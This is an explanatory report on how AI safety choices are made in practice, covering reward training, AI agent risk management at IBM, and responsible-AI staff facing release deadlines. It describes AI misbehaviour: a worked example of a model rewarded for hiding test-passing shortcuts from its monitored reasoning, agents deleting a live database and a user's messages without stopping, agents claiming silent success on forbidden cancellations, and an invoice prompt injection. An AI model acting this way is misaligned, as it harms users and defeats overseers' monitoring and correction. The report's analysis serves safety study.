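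The wording of the rating question matters too. The Peking dataset includes judgments of which reply was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. Buyl and colleagues compared the rankings of principles that these judgments implied. The helpfulness ranking ordered 25.6 percent of principle pairs differently from the overall ranking, and the safety ranking ordered 32.1 percent differently. So whoever chooses between "better" and "safer" on the rating form changes which principles rank higher, even if the form doesn't mention any principles.

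It is less clear how much of this reaches the finished chatbot. The reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained ranked the principles much as the human raters did, with discrepancies of 14 to 21 percent. But training two small language models with these reward models brought neither closer to the raters' priorities. On the Anthropic data, the discrepancy for Llama-3 8B was 69 percent before training and 71 percent afterward. The researchers measured this by asking the model which of two replies it preferred, not by examining what it wrote. Llama-3 also went against the consensus about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance, so it may have handled the question badly. The experiment is a reason to check whether training passes on the raters' judgment, but it doesn't establish that training at a large developer fails to do so.

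### A penalty on the wrong text

Reward signals can come from automated checks as well as from raters. If a model is writing software, the training system can run tests and award points when they pass. The model could then take a shortcut that earns the points without doing the task, such as writing a program that contains the answers the tests expect instead of calculating them. Developers therefore penalize shortcuts. They also read what a model writes while working out its answer, or have another model read it, because the model sometimes openly describes a shortcut there.

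Suppose engineers set a penalty of 0.8 points for taking shortcuts, but the training software accidentally applies it to the model's written reasoning, so the model loses points only when it mentions a shortcut. Passing the tests earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 40 percent of the time, and a shortcut always passes.

| What the model does | Average score if the penalty is on the shortcut | Average score if the penalty is on mentioning it |
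| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Honest work scores highest when the scoring rule penalizes taking a shortcut. If the rule instead penalizes mentioning the shortcut, a model scores highest by taking it and leaving it out of its reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more common, even if nobody wanted it.

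A team that counted only the shortcuts the model described in its reasoning would see an improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

The decision to penalize shortcuts in this example was sensible, but a mistake in setting up the run rewarded the model for hiding them, which nobody had decided to do. The mistake affects safety as a deliberate decision could, because it makes the system more likely to act against its developers' intentions, but there is no proposal for anyone to object to. Even a review board that had approved the penalty would have no reason to suspect a problem. To find it, someone would have to check which text the penalty applied to in that run, or compare the model's reasoning with what it did.

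Such a mistake can also make later reviews less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". If assessors look for cheating partly by reading a model's reasoning, a model that has learned to leave the cheating out of that reasoning will seem better behaved than it is. Errors that nobody notices aren't counted, so it is hard to know how common such mistakes are.

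### Do written specifications bring these choices into review?

Several developers now publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes how both companies use these documents in training. At OpenAI, researchers who work on training from human feedback use the Model Spec as a guide, and models also learn from the text directly. At Anthropic, a model judges replies against the constitution, and its judgments become the reward signal. A developer could therefore reply that the important choices are now made in a document that people can read, debate and approve before training begins, rather than by thousands of anonymous raters.

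A written rule about when to recommend a doctor gives reviewers something to disagree with, unlike 40 unexplained choices about aspirin. Written rules also let people outside the company contribute. From January to April 2024, Feng and colleagues observed 19 online workshops in which nine mental health experts helped OpenAI draft rules for answering users' mental health questions. The experts sorted example questions into categories, proposed rules in a shared spreadsheet, merged similar ones and voted. Feng and colleagues then built a tool for this work and tested it with 22 experts in mental health and law. Groups wrote more rules that were new relative to existing documents, such as the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, when they used the tool than when they used a simpler version. The new rules included more specific ones on when a model should defer to a human expert and on asking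 for essential information early in a conversation.

But someone still has to decide what happens when two rules conflict. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that its model compared replies using one principle from the constitution at a time, though it saw each principle many times during training. In the aspirin example, the model would favor the reply suggesting aspirin when it drew "be helpful" and the reply suggesting a doctor when it drew "refer to experts." If the two principles came up equally often, the choices would split evenly and the reward model would learn to give both replies the same score. The people who wrote the constitution could have approved every word without anyone deciding that these two replies were equally good.

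Rewriting the document only partly helps. Buyl and colleagues note that adding principles leaves fewer cases where none applies, but probably creates more conflicts. Removing controversial principles or narrowing them reduces conflicts, but can leave more cases without guidance. A developer can also rank the principles so that one always takes priority. This would at least make the decision visible, but a rule that always put referring to experts above being helpful would send everyone with a headache to a clinic. The human raters didn't behave this way either, as none of the 21 principles took priority in every conflict.

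Evidence on whether training follows these documents is mixed. Feng and colleagues cite research in which training on written principles made models safer, but they also warn that models can misinterpret vague rules and that contradictory rules send a confusing signal. In their workshops, the experts tested draft rules by giving them to a model as instructions. This method is quick and useful, but a rule that works as an instruction may have a different effect after raters have applied it to thousands of comparisons and a reward model has generalized from their choices.

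Buyl and colleagues also examined three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. All three tended to rank supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top. The human raters in the Anthropic data instead gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty. Written principles may have contributed to the difference, but so may similarities in companies' training data, and the study can't separate the two effects.

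A specification therefore moves some choices into a reviewable document and leaves others in the rating form, the mix of raters and the scoring code. Reviewers can also approve a bad rule, as they did with Meta's content standards for its chatbots. Someone also has to choose which questions the rules cover. In the mental health workshops, OpenAI or one of its collaborators set each week's agenda, and OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid the experts. Miceli and colleagues recommend that clients record the instructions they gave annotators, how they resolved ambiguities, and whose reasoning produced the categories. For a chatbot, the equivalent record would need to include the scoring code for each training run, because a penalty on the wrong text would show up there and not in the specification.

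## Developers of AI agents at IBM decide which risks to fix

An agent is an AI product in which a language model uses other software to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching a database, sending an email or deleting a file. If a chatbot gives bad advice about a payment, the user decides whether to follow it, but an agent can make the payment itself. Training influences what the model tries to do, while the product team decides which actions it can take and who must approve them first.

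In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM about deciding which risks to fix. The developers came from different product teams, most often in customer support, information technology and corporate services. All of them had built agents for users and worked on the agents' risks.

Before the interview, each developer picked the three principles that most concerned them for their product from a list of eight that included fairness, accountability, and reliability and safety. They then rated how relevant the risks listed under those three principles were. The researchers randomly chose five of the risks the developer had rated relevant. During the interview, the developer ranked these five by importance and explained the ranking.

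The last exercise was a bow-tie analysis, a diagram with a risk in the middle. On the left go its causes, each with preventive controls that should stop it from leading to the risk. On the right go the consequences, each with protective controls that should limit the damage. Each developer drew one for a risk that their team had tried to reduce. If the money helper's team did this for the risk that the assistant pays a fraudster, part of the diagram might read:

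| Side | Cause or consequence | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | An invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a new account | The payment tool accepts only accounts the user has approved |
| Left | A fraudster coaches the customer by phone | The first payment to any new account waits a day |
| Right | The customer loses the rent money | The bank can recall the payment |
| Right | The fraudster tries other customers | An alert goes to the fraud team |

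The exercise gets developers to name what they built, which is more informative than asking whether they care about safety. But the researchers relied on the developers' own accounts. They studied one company and recruited people who had already worked on risks, so the average team may well do less. The three people who coded the interviews worked at IBM at the time, although they developed the themes with outside researchers. IBM also had an AI Ethics Board and company-wide governance software, but Lee and colleagues didn't assess how well these covered agents. The study is therefore good evidence of what developers decide, but it reveals very little about what formal review at IBM would have caught.

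### What worried the developers

| Concern | Developers who raised it, of 35 |
| --- | --- |
| The model gets things wrong | 19 |
| Nobody can explain or trace the agent's actions | 16 |
| The agent leaks confidential or personal information | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and data | 10 |
| The agent breaks the rules it was given | 8 |
| The agent's behavior can't be reproduced | 8 |
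| Responsibility for the agent's actions is unclear | 8 |
| Errors build up across the system's parts | 7 |
| Delays build up across the system's parts | 4 |
| An outsider takes control of the agent | 3 |

These figures count people who raised a concern, so they don't measure how often anything went wrong. But some concerns came from experience. A cybersecurity team flagged one developer's agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that holds everything else on a computer. This is one of the few cases in the interviews where someone outside the product team caught a problem.

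Reproducibility affects safety because a team can't easily fix a failure it can't reproduce. One team had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries. The agent could handle more kinds of questions, but "at a cost of repeatability".

### Which risks moved up the list

Developers ranked a risk higher when it threatened the product. Fourteen considered whether the risk would make the agent worse at its task, and 13 considered whether it would put users off. Twelve considered how bad a failure would be once the agent was in use, 11 considered whether the risk could break the law, and nine considered whether it mattered to clients or current business goals. One developer ranked leaks of personal data to outside tools near the top because clients always worried about them. Another gave a low rank to the risk of exploiting users' trust because it was "much longer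 along the road map, not right now".

Developers also prioritized risks they didn't know how to fix over those that looked simple to fix. This is a reasonable way to direct research effort, but it could leave simple fixes undone for months.

Ranking a risk highly didn't guarantee that developers would fix it. Twenty-two developers said that mitigations added engineering work, which continued after launch because the controls needed maintenance. Twelve said that mitigations made the agent less useful or less accurate, ten said that they competed with other business priorities, and nine said that there wasn't time. One team with few engineers "prioritized other functionalities first".

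Fifteen developers saw some risks as someone else's responsibility. One relied on a tool from another IBM team, whose code had a security hole that was "not a priority for them". The developer's team couldn't fix the hole and had to work around it. Responsible AI staff could have complained about it but probably couldn't have ordered a fix. Another product combined agents that different teams had built, and when an action failed, it was hard to tell whose agent was at fault.

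### Tools, permissions and approval steps

An agent can act only through the tools its developers connect, so the list of tools is a schema choice, like the labels for payment requests in the money helper. Several IBM developers used this choice to make their products safer. One gave the agent only tools with narrow, clearly described purposes. Another made sure the agent never used a confidential sales database together with Google Search, because the search engine wasn't approved to receive the data. Others gave the agent the same data permissions as the person using it, or designed its actions to be reversible.

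*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes implicit authority, which is inferred from an instruction or the session, from explicit authority, which is written into something like a digital token that limits what the agent may do and for how long. If a user tells an agent to tidy their inbox and its authority is implicit, the model has to judge whether tidying includes permanent deletion. If a token allows only archiving, the agent can't delete any emails even if the model misjudges the request.

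Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 16 let people set boundaries, such as which folders an agent can reach. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 accepted written policies. Badly chosen boundaries can lead to data loss. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a development task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a configuration that let the agent write to live systems. That configuration left the database's safety dependent on the model's behavior.

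Developers also decide which steps need a person's approval. One IBM agent asked for approval before running a function that deleted policies, and another let users revise its plan for a customer-support case. But an approval step protects people only if they refuse the right actions. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

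One group of participants reviewed every action and approved or refused it. They blocked 60 percent of the seven unrequested actions. A second group reviewed only the actions that a model passed on to them, which included all seven unrequested ones, and blocked 54 percent of those seven. A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and blocked 40 percent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

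Of the 34 people who made a decision on every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which would do little harm, but 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and some people may have welcomed the extra help. A team that counts "the user confirms" as a control in its bow-tie diagram should still probably assume that the control will fail fairly often.

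Asking too many questions also causes problems, because people who see dozens of prompts stop reading them. But users seem to complain more about agents that act without asking. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified user reports of agent failures and found that 4.2 percent involved an agent taking a consequential step without asking, while 1.2 percent involved one asking needlessly.

### Whether 80 percent is accurate enough

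To stop errors from cascading through a task, one IBM developer set a minimum score for an agent that worked on computer systems: "if it goes below 80%, that means the agent is actively harming your system". Lee and colleagues don't say whether a lower score would have blocked a release. They also don't say whether the 80 percent applied to each step or to the whole task, which makes a large difference.

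If every step succeeds with probability p, and one step's result doesn't affect another's, the chance of getting all n steps right is

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

For a task of ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy at each step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% |

An agent that only just meets an 80 percent minimum for accuracy at each step would complete about one in nine ten-step tasks without an error. To complete 80 percent of these tasks correctly, it would need to be about 97.8 percent accurate at each step.

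The formula can also show how long a task an agent can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it to argue that small gains in accuracy matter a great deal once accuracy is high. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent per step increases the number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run falls below one half from 69 to 693, which makes the feasible task ten times longer.

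Real agents sometimes do better than the formula predicts and sometimes worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls it only a baseline, because an agent may notice a mistake and recover, and because errors depend on one another. An agent that has picked the wrong server may get the next nine steps wrong for the same reason, so errors cluster in a few runs and more runs have none. But mistakes left in an agent's history can also make its later steps less accurate. In one set of 2,518 recorded runs that the paper cites, agents rarely caught their own errors.

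Design also affects how often a system makes mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divided a task into the smallest possible steps and completed more than a million of them without a mistake. Someone had to define the steps beforehand, which is often the hard part of office work.

Accuracy scores also count all mistakes equally. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time and occasionally misreads a log is much safer than one that is right 99 percent of the time and occasionally deletes a folder. A minimum accuracy requirement limits how often the agent fails, while its tools and permissions limit how much damage each failure can do.

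### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the code

The IBM developers typically wrote their agents' rules into a prompt, including rules about which information an agent could share with outside tools. One developer said these rules were "not really constraints" because the agent could violate them. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and didn't stop when told to.

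A system prompt can fail in this way because it is text that the model reads along with the user's messages, documents and the results of earlier steps. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but the next action still depends on how the model responds to all of that text. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on such instructions. Some found benefits, such as fewer unsafe outputs when a prompt stated explicit values. Others found that models followed some rules more reliably than others, lost track of them in long conversations, or broke them despite direct orders. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt reads as if it satisfies a principle but doesn't reliably produce the behavior.

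The papers date from 2022 to 2025, so they don't cover the newest models. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in situations designed to provoke violations. The model took forbidden actions more than 98 percent of the time without the policy and 13 to 15 percent of the time with the policy in its prompt, which is still a higher failure rate than a bank would accept for payments.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied a simulated airline whose policy forbids some cancellations. If a customer asks for a forbidden cancellation and the model agrees, the model sends the booking number to the cancellation tool, which checks only that the booking exists before cancelling it. No error appears, and the agent reports success. Among the failures of an agent based on GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, 78 percent were silent in this way.

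Reddy and colleagues put a small program in front of the tool. Before any cancellation, the program runs the same check no matter how persuasive the customer has been. It looks up the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. It then allows the call or rejects it with a reason, so that the agent can try something else.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured the difference more directly. The agent, based on a small open model, had the policy in its prompt throughout. In the airline test, 66.3 percent of its actions that changed a record broke the policy. When software also enforced rules that a model had extracted from the same policy, the figure fell to 2.6 percent. In a retail test, it fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent.

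Code can also enforce a rule that is wrong. Yu and colleagues' system first turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools needed to log in. Yu and colleagues added automatic checks to catch such mistakes. One of the four checks that Reddy and colleagues wrote was right in only 5 percent of the cases it blocked.

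Some rules are hard to put into code. A program can check whether the user has approved a payee, but not whether the assistant is encouraging someone to spend too much. Other rules are hard for the agent to follow because it lacks the facts needed to apply them. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding rules to the prompt reduced violations from 95.3 to 40.7 percent of risky cases, but the agents still lacked those facts. A check in code can look them up if a developer has connected it to the right records.

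Many controls at IBM used a second language model to check the first, which put them between a prompt and a fixed rule. Seventeen of the 35 developers worried that such controls were inconsistent, and one called them "another point of failure".

The prompt forbids certain cancellations, but a reviewer who reads only the prompt before launch can't tell whether the tool enforces that rule. To find out, the reviewer would have to read the tool's code or try to make the agent break the rule.

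### When a safer agent is a less capable one

Lee and colleagues' central finding is that developers often made agents safer by removing features that made them agents. Fifteen developers replaced some of the agent's freedom with fixed actions, responses or formats. Eight restricted its tools, seven required a person to confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals. The team whose agent wrote its own database queries ended up with a "predefined workflow". Another developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

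Teams elsewhere make similar trade-offs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people working on 86 agents in live or pilot use. Sixty-eight percent of the surveyed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams used predefined workflows. Some agents could only read data, and engineers carried out any changes. The data are from 2025, and agents have become much more capable since, so these limits may now be looser.

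But this trade-off isn't inevitable. In the airline test, adding checks in code raised the share of tasks the GPT-4o mini agent completed correctly from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once and treat the result as suggestive. The checks improved performance because an airline agent that cancels the wrong booking has failed at its task. They blocked only actions that were never part of the job, whereas a fixed workflow also rules out useful actions that nobody anticipated.

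Even a well-targeted rule can block legitimate actions. In a simulated bank, Yu and colleagues' software allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or paid before. It stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also refused a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only on the bill. A team that measures completed tasks will count that refusal as a failure, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

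### What a business ranking catches

A developer who ranks risks by their threat to the product will still catch many real dangers. An agent that deletes a client's files is unsafe and bad for sales. One developer, whose agent answered credit card questions, wouldn't accept invented answers because the field was regulated and errors could cost users heavily. Clients in regulated fields wanted a record of every step an agent took, which would also help anyone who later investigated an accident. In these cases, commercial pressure may get risks fixed faster than a review board would, since the developer doesn't have to wait for a meeting.

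It works less well when the people harmed aren't customers or don't notice the harm. Lee and colleagues found that developers paid less attention to job losses and end users' privacy. Yet an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries had found that both were among the public's main worries about AI. The method may exaggerate this gap, because developers who hadn't chosen the principle covering social wellbeing couldn't rank job losses. But developers chose the principles that concerned them most, so their choices are also evidence of the gap. Fourteen developers did worry about leaks, perhaps partly because a leak of personal data can lose a client.

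A team's ranking of risks is least reliable when a harm improves the metrics the team tracks. An agent that exploits users' trust may keep them coming back, and the one developer quoted on that risk had put off addressing it. Silent errors are also easy to miss, because when a task finishes without an error message, the team has no reason to give the risk higher priority.

Laws can change what counts as a business risk. Eleven developers ranked risks partly by the legal or financial penalties they could bring, and Lee and colleagues cite the EU's data protection law and its AI Act as reasons for prioritizing a risk. But one developer, whose job was to make the agent's behavior as reproducible as possible, called regulatory concerns "not really my concern" and said the organization was responsible for whatever remained.

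## Responsible AI staff and the release date

Responsible AI staff rarely own a product, so they have to persuade the people who do, usually before a release date that someone else has set. Two interview studies, published in 2023 and 2024, describe how this works.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Four had machine learning jobs with no ethics role, and were included because ethics staff have to persuade people like them. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars. They contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. These refusals could have skewed the sample in either direction, since people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but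 those with the most to tell may have signed the strictest agreements.

Ahlawat and colleagues held their 26 interviews by video between February and July 2023, when product teams were racing to add generative AI. Half of the participants worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell software to businesses. The researchers left out legal and policy teams because they wanted to interview the people closest to the product. Several participants lost their jobs before the study began or after their interview.

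### Launches, numbers and reorganizations

Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams were generally friendly. Kate (the study uses pseudonyms), who had held ethics roles at several companies, said people were happy to take part. Difficulties began when a recommendation needed time, money or product changes.

Senior leaders set launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the budget. A fairness test might need a new dataset or fresh labels, and if nobody had set money aside, responsible AI staff had to ask the product team to pay. Sam, who had left a large company for a nonprofit, said that nobody was hostile, but a team might answer, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." A team could therefore turn down a recommendation because of the deadline, without having to argue that the recommendation was wrong.

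Recommendations from responsible AI staff had a better chance early in a project, when they could still change its direction. But teams often came to the staff after they had trained the model. Gabriel, who worked on ethics at a large company, thought that most of the anger about reviews would disappear if the reviews started sooner, and wondered why teams came so late. One likely reason is that most of these companies didn't require teams to consult the staff at all. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team for holding up a launch, because they had nothing to gain by doing so.

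Companies also steer their teams with a few headline figures, such as revenue or monthly users, and harm that never happened doesn't show up in any of them. James, a doctoral student, was an intern at a company that earned its money from user engagement. His team had to find evidence that leaving the company's AI features unrestricted would cost more than slowing them down. In effect, they had to show that

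chance of a scandal × cost of the scandal > revenue lost by slowing down

Suppose an A/B test shows that restricting the features would lose $2 million a year in revenue. A scandal would cost $100 million and has an estimated 1 to 5 percent chance of happening in any year. The expected loss from a scandal is therefore $1 million to $5 million a year, so the evidence doesn't settle whether to restrict the features. On this evidence, a company will leave them alone if it requires proof before slowing anything down, but restrict them if it requires proof that they are safe. James never saw evidence strong enough to meet the company's standard. The comparison also counts only the company's losses and omits harm to people who never complain.

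When responsible AI staff recommended a fairness test, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and whether it was 80 or 85 percent. Often there was no answer in the law or in research. Without a pass mark, a team can track the results but can't use the test to block a launch.

Frequent reorganizations made this work harder. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried. Staff without formal authority depend on knowing people. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out which member of a team had the most influence and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. After a reorganization, he might have to start again. Staff also tended to work closely with teams that cared about ethics and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, so the teams least interested in ethics may have received the least scrutiny.

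Some product teams may have had no responsible AI staff. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. This is a small sample of acquaintances, but one of the formal interviews suggests the same. Siva, a director with no ethics role, had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that each team had its own standards, that the company reviewed launches, and that ethical problems "rarely surface". Yet academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The company formally reviewed Siva's products before launch, but apparently didn't check them for such bias.

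### The personal risk of objecting

If no procedure requires a team to stop, somebody has to volunteer to ask them to. Sam called it "a risky thing to do" to be loud about slowing a product down. People earned promotions by meeting launch dates and improving the headline figures, and a delay could hurt both. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected that if a serious problem came up close to a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to act as a whistleblower without protection. He also thought staff in his position were often too junior to tell a team to cancel a launch.

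Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, said that the people most invested in the work often belonged to marginalized groups. She said they felt obliged to speak up but had to do so very diplomatically. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported, as evidence of what could happen to people who spoke up.

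The study documents stress and fear among its interviewees, but no dismissals for raising a concern. Fear can still keep people from raising a problem at a launch meeting, and an unspoken concern leaves no record for a later inquiry. Before the *Challenger* launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers at least raised their objection, although their own managers overruled it.

### Measuring a harm and fixing it

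Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff had much more control over measuring harms than over reducing them. Participants could talk at length about how they found problems and built tests for them, but could say much less about what product teams did with the results.

A measurement doesn't interfere with the product team's work, but a mitigation uses engineers' time, removes something from the product or delays the launch. One participant's team had added a fairness measure to the company's A/B testing software, but found that "having people take action on it is another" matter. Successful mitigations are also hard to take credit for, because staff can't easily prove that the harm would otherwise have happened. They need such proof when the company decides whose budget to cut.

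The clearest example comes from an applied scientist whose company wanted help fixing problems in a major product before its launch. The scientist summed up the instructions as "You have 3 months before we ship", and said it wouldn't matter what the staff found or thought, as long as they did their best. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but the procedures could improve the product only in ways that fitted into three months. If the scientist had found a problem that took six months to fix, the company would apparently have launched with the problem rather than postpone.

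The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw that function as an exciting selling point. It accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system, but left the disputed function, where the two teams' goals conflicted most directly, unchanged.

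The scientist reported that product teams hadn't given the ethics staff a way to test the version that users would get, so the staff had to write their own programs to collect its output and examine it properly.

### Fixes for a later release

Software teams usually release a basic version first, called a minimum viable product, and improve it in later releases. *Minimum Viable Ethics*, a paper by Ahlawat and colleagues whose title adapts the term, reports that product teams planned between two weeks and three months ahead. Some responsible AI staff negotiated a schedule with them that put the most important fixes before the launch and the others in the next few releases.

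The harm from delaying a fix depends on who gets the early versions. Suppose a flaw in the money helper causes one user in 10,000 to lose money each week. With two million users, that is 200 people a week. If the team moves the fix from the first release to the third, twelve weeks later, 2,400 people lose money before it arrives. If only 20,000 test users have the product during those weeks, the number is 24. At companies with established reviews, staff considered the audience for each release when deciding what to require. A staged fix can be sensible if the audience grows only as the fixes arrive.

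Planning around the release date works badly for repairs that take longer than the planning period. Collecting new training data might take five months, and a team that plans three months ahead can always find a reason to start with something shorter. Ahlawat and colleagues found that long ethics projects outside the product team's formal goals were likely to be passed over repeatedly, and they advise staff to divide these projects into smaller steps. Planning was also hard when staff didn't know the release date. One participant said that product teams sometimes kept it secret even from colleagues who were trying to prepare for the launch.

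Some staff defended early release, arguing that nobody can foresee every problem and that a company learns more from seeing how people really use a product than from being overly cautious. One agreed with their company's decision to advertise a new system as very experimental, because this left "room for it to mess up". But staff at different companies also said that people inside the company already knew about some of the problems that dominated the news after a generative AI release, and that the company had not made fixing them a priority. In those cases the company learned little from the release about whether the problem existed, though it may have learned how much the public minded.

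Late involvement also affected which fixes people proposed. One participant said product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end, so this participant concentrated on fixes that were still possible then and spent less time recommending slower ones, such as new data.

In the money helper's case, the labeling guide put conversations in which a fraudster coaches the customer under "other". If the staff arrive nine months before launch, they can ask for a new label, have the old conversations relabeled, and get the engineers to retrain the model. Two weeks before launch, they can only add a list of forbidden phrases, such as "move your money to a safe account". The list catches only fraudsters who use those words, and it may also cut off a customer who repeats a phrase to ask whether a call was a scam.

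One company in the study similarly introduced a company-wide list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems at the company. The applied scientist with the three-month deadline estimated that product teams would choose such patches "9 times out of 10" if they left out the responsible AI staff. A patch can still be useful because it may reduce harm while engineers work on the cause. But once the visible problem is gone, the team may move on to new features without fixing the cause.

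The paper's participant numbers show that this one scientist was the source for the three-month deadline, the dispute over the generative AI product, the story about test access and the estimate about patches. Other participants also described a lack of authority, staged fixes and late involvement, so the general finding doesn't depend on one person. But many of the most revealing details do, and they may reflect one company more than the other seven.

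### When the staff did have influence

At some companies, responsible AI staff had won a fixed place in the release process. One participant recalled that a release review started as a voluntary step, with ethics staff "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to come, and later became compulsory with the leadership's support. Several participants said that senior leaders read the review documents closely, asked how the team had chosen its tests, and pointed out results that looked cherry-picked. These accounts suggest that such reviews are not purely ceremonial.

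A small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment classed a product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve it. This process deals with both the late start and the lack of authority, and these interviewees mostly liked it.

A common way to get ethics checks into the schedule is to attach them to a review that teams already expect. Wesley Deng and coauthors called this "piggybacking" in a 2023 study, summarized by Ahlawat and colleagues, and gave the example of adding a fairness checklist to a privacy review. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants said the responsible AI review had become "just another thing that teams have to go through", along with the privacy, accessibility and security reviews. Teams knew it was coming, so they had to think about harms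 beforehand. But the check also takes on the faults of the older review. Ahlawat and colleagues cite Waldman, who argues that privacy reviews often produce extensive paperwork and little protection.

The fairness and toxicity measures in A/B testing software gave staff a different kind of influence, since engineers saw them without having to ask. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest checking whether such a measure matters by counting how often an update crosses a set threshold and the company approves it anyway. If 40 updates cross the threshold in a year and 38 go ahead unchanged, the measure has little effect. If engineers revise 20 of the 40, it has a real effect, even though nobody on the ethics team can veto an update. Companies that have these measures could work this out from their own records.

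Four participants described executives or managers who sided with the staff and pushed for mitigations that product leaders didn't want. Ahlawat and colleagues give no example of an executive postponing a launch, so this is evidence that leaders backed particular fixes, not delays. Lawyers seem to have had more power. One participant said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, that would override any amount of disagreement among executives. Staff also gained temporary control in a crisis, for example during an election. During one such period, an engineer built a tool to identify sensitive content, and it grew into a lasting project.

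In most of these successes, the ethical problem was also a legal risk, a product flaw or a threat to the company's reputation. Ahlawat and colleagues use "minimum viable ethics" for the narrow range of work that gets done under these conditions. A product manager on an ethics team said that if a fairness problem carried no legal risk in the near future and fixing it would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get the work started. An engineer who wanted to improve local community content met resistance because that content was too small a part of the platform to affect the main goals. The IBM developers ranked risks in much the same way without any ethics staff, which suggests that the staff had partly adopted the product teams' priorities to be heard. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product.

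Not all of the staff wanted more power. Nine of the 26 saw their main contribution as giving product teams good analysis, and thought they lacked the background to make the final decision. Some said this because they didn't own the product, but others agreed in principle that product teams should decide. The applied scientist with the three-month deadline was frustrated when teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but said that having product managers decide was "the right way", since a model also has to be useful and affordable.

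There is a good argument for leaving the release date to the product manager. An ethics team that could stop any launch would have little reason to consider what users lose when a useful product arrives late, while the product manager has to weigh that loss against the risks. But the product manager's promotion may depend on the launch, and the people at risk may not be customers. It is also unclear whether product managers can move the date. Smith and colleagues list delaying a shipment among the actions that need the organization's backing, whereas a team can do its own review and take precautions with private data without it. If the ethics staff leave the decision to a product manager who can't delay without support from above, the executives' date will stand unless one of them intervenes.

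### What has changed since 2023

Before Ali and colleagues described these problems, Rakova and colleagues had already found weak decision-making structures with nobody clearly accountable, and companies that chose ethics projects in reaction to events. More recent research shows real changes in how companies organize the work, but less change in how much they prioritize it.

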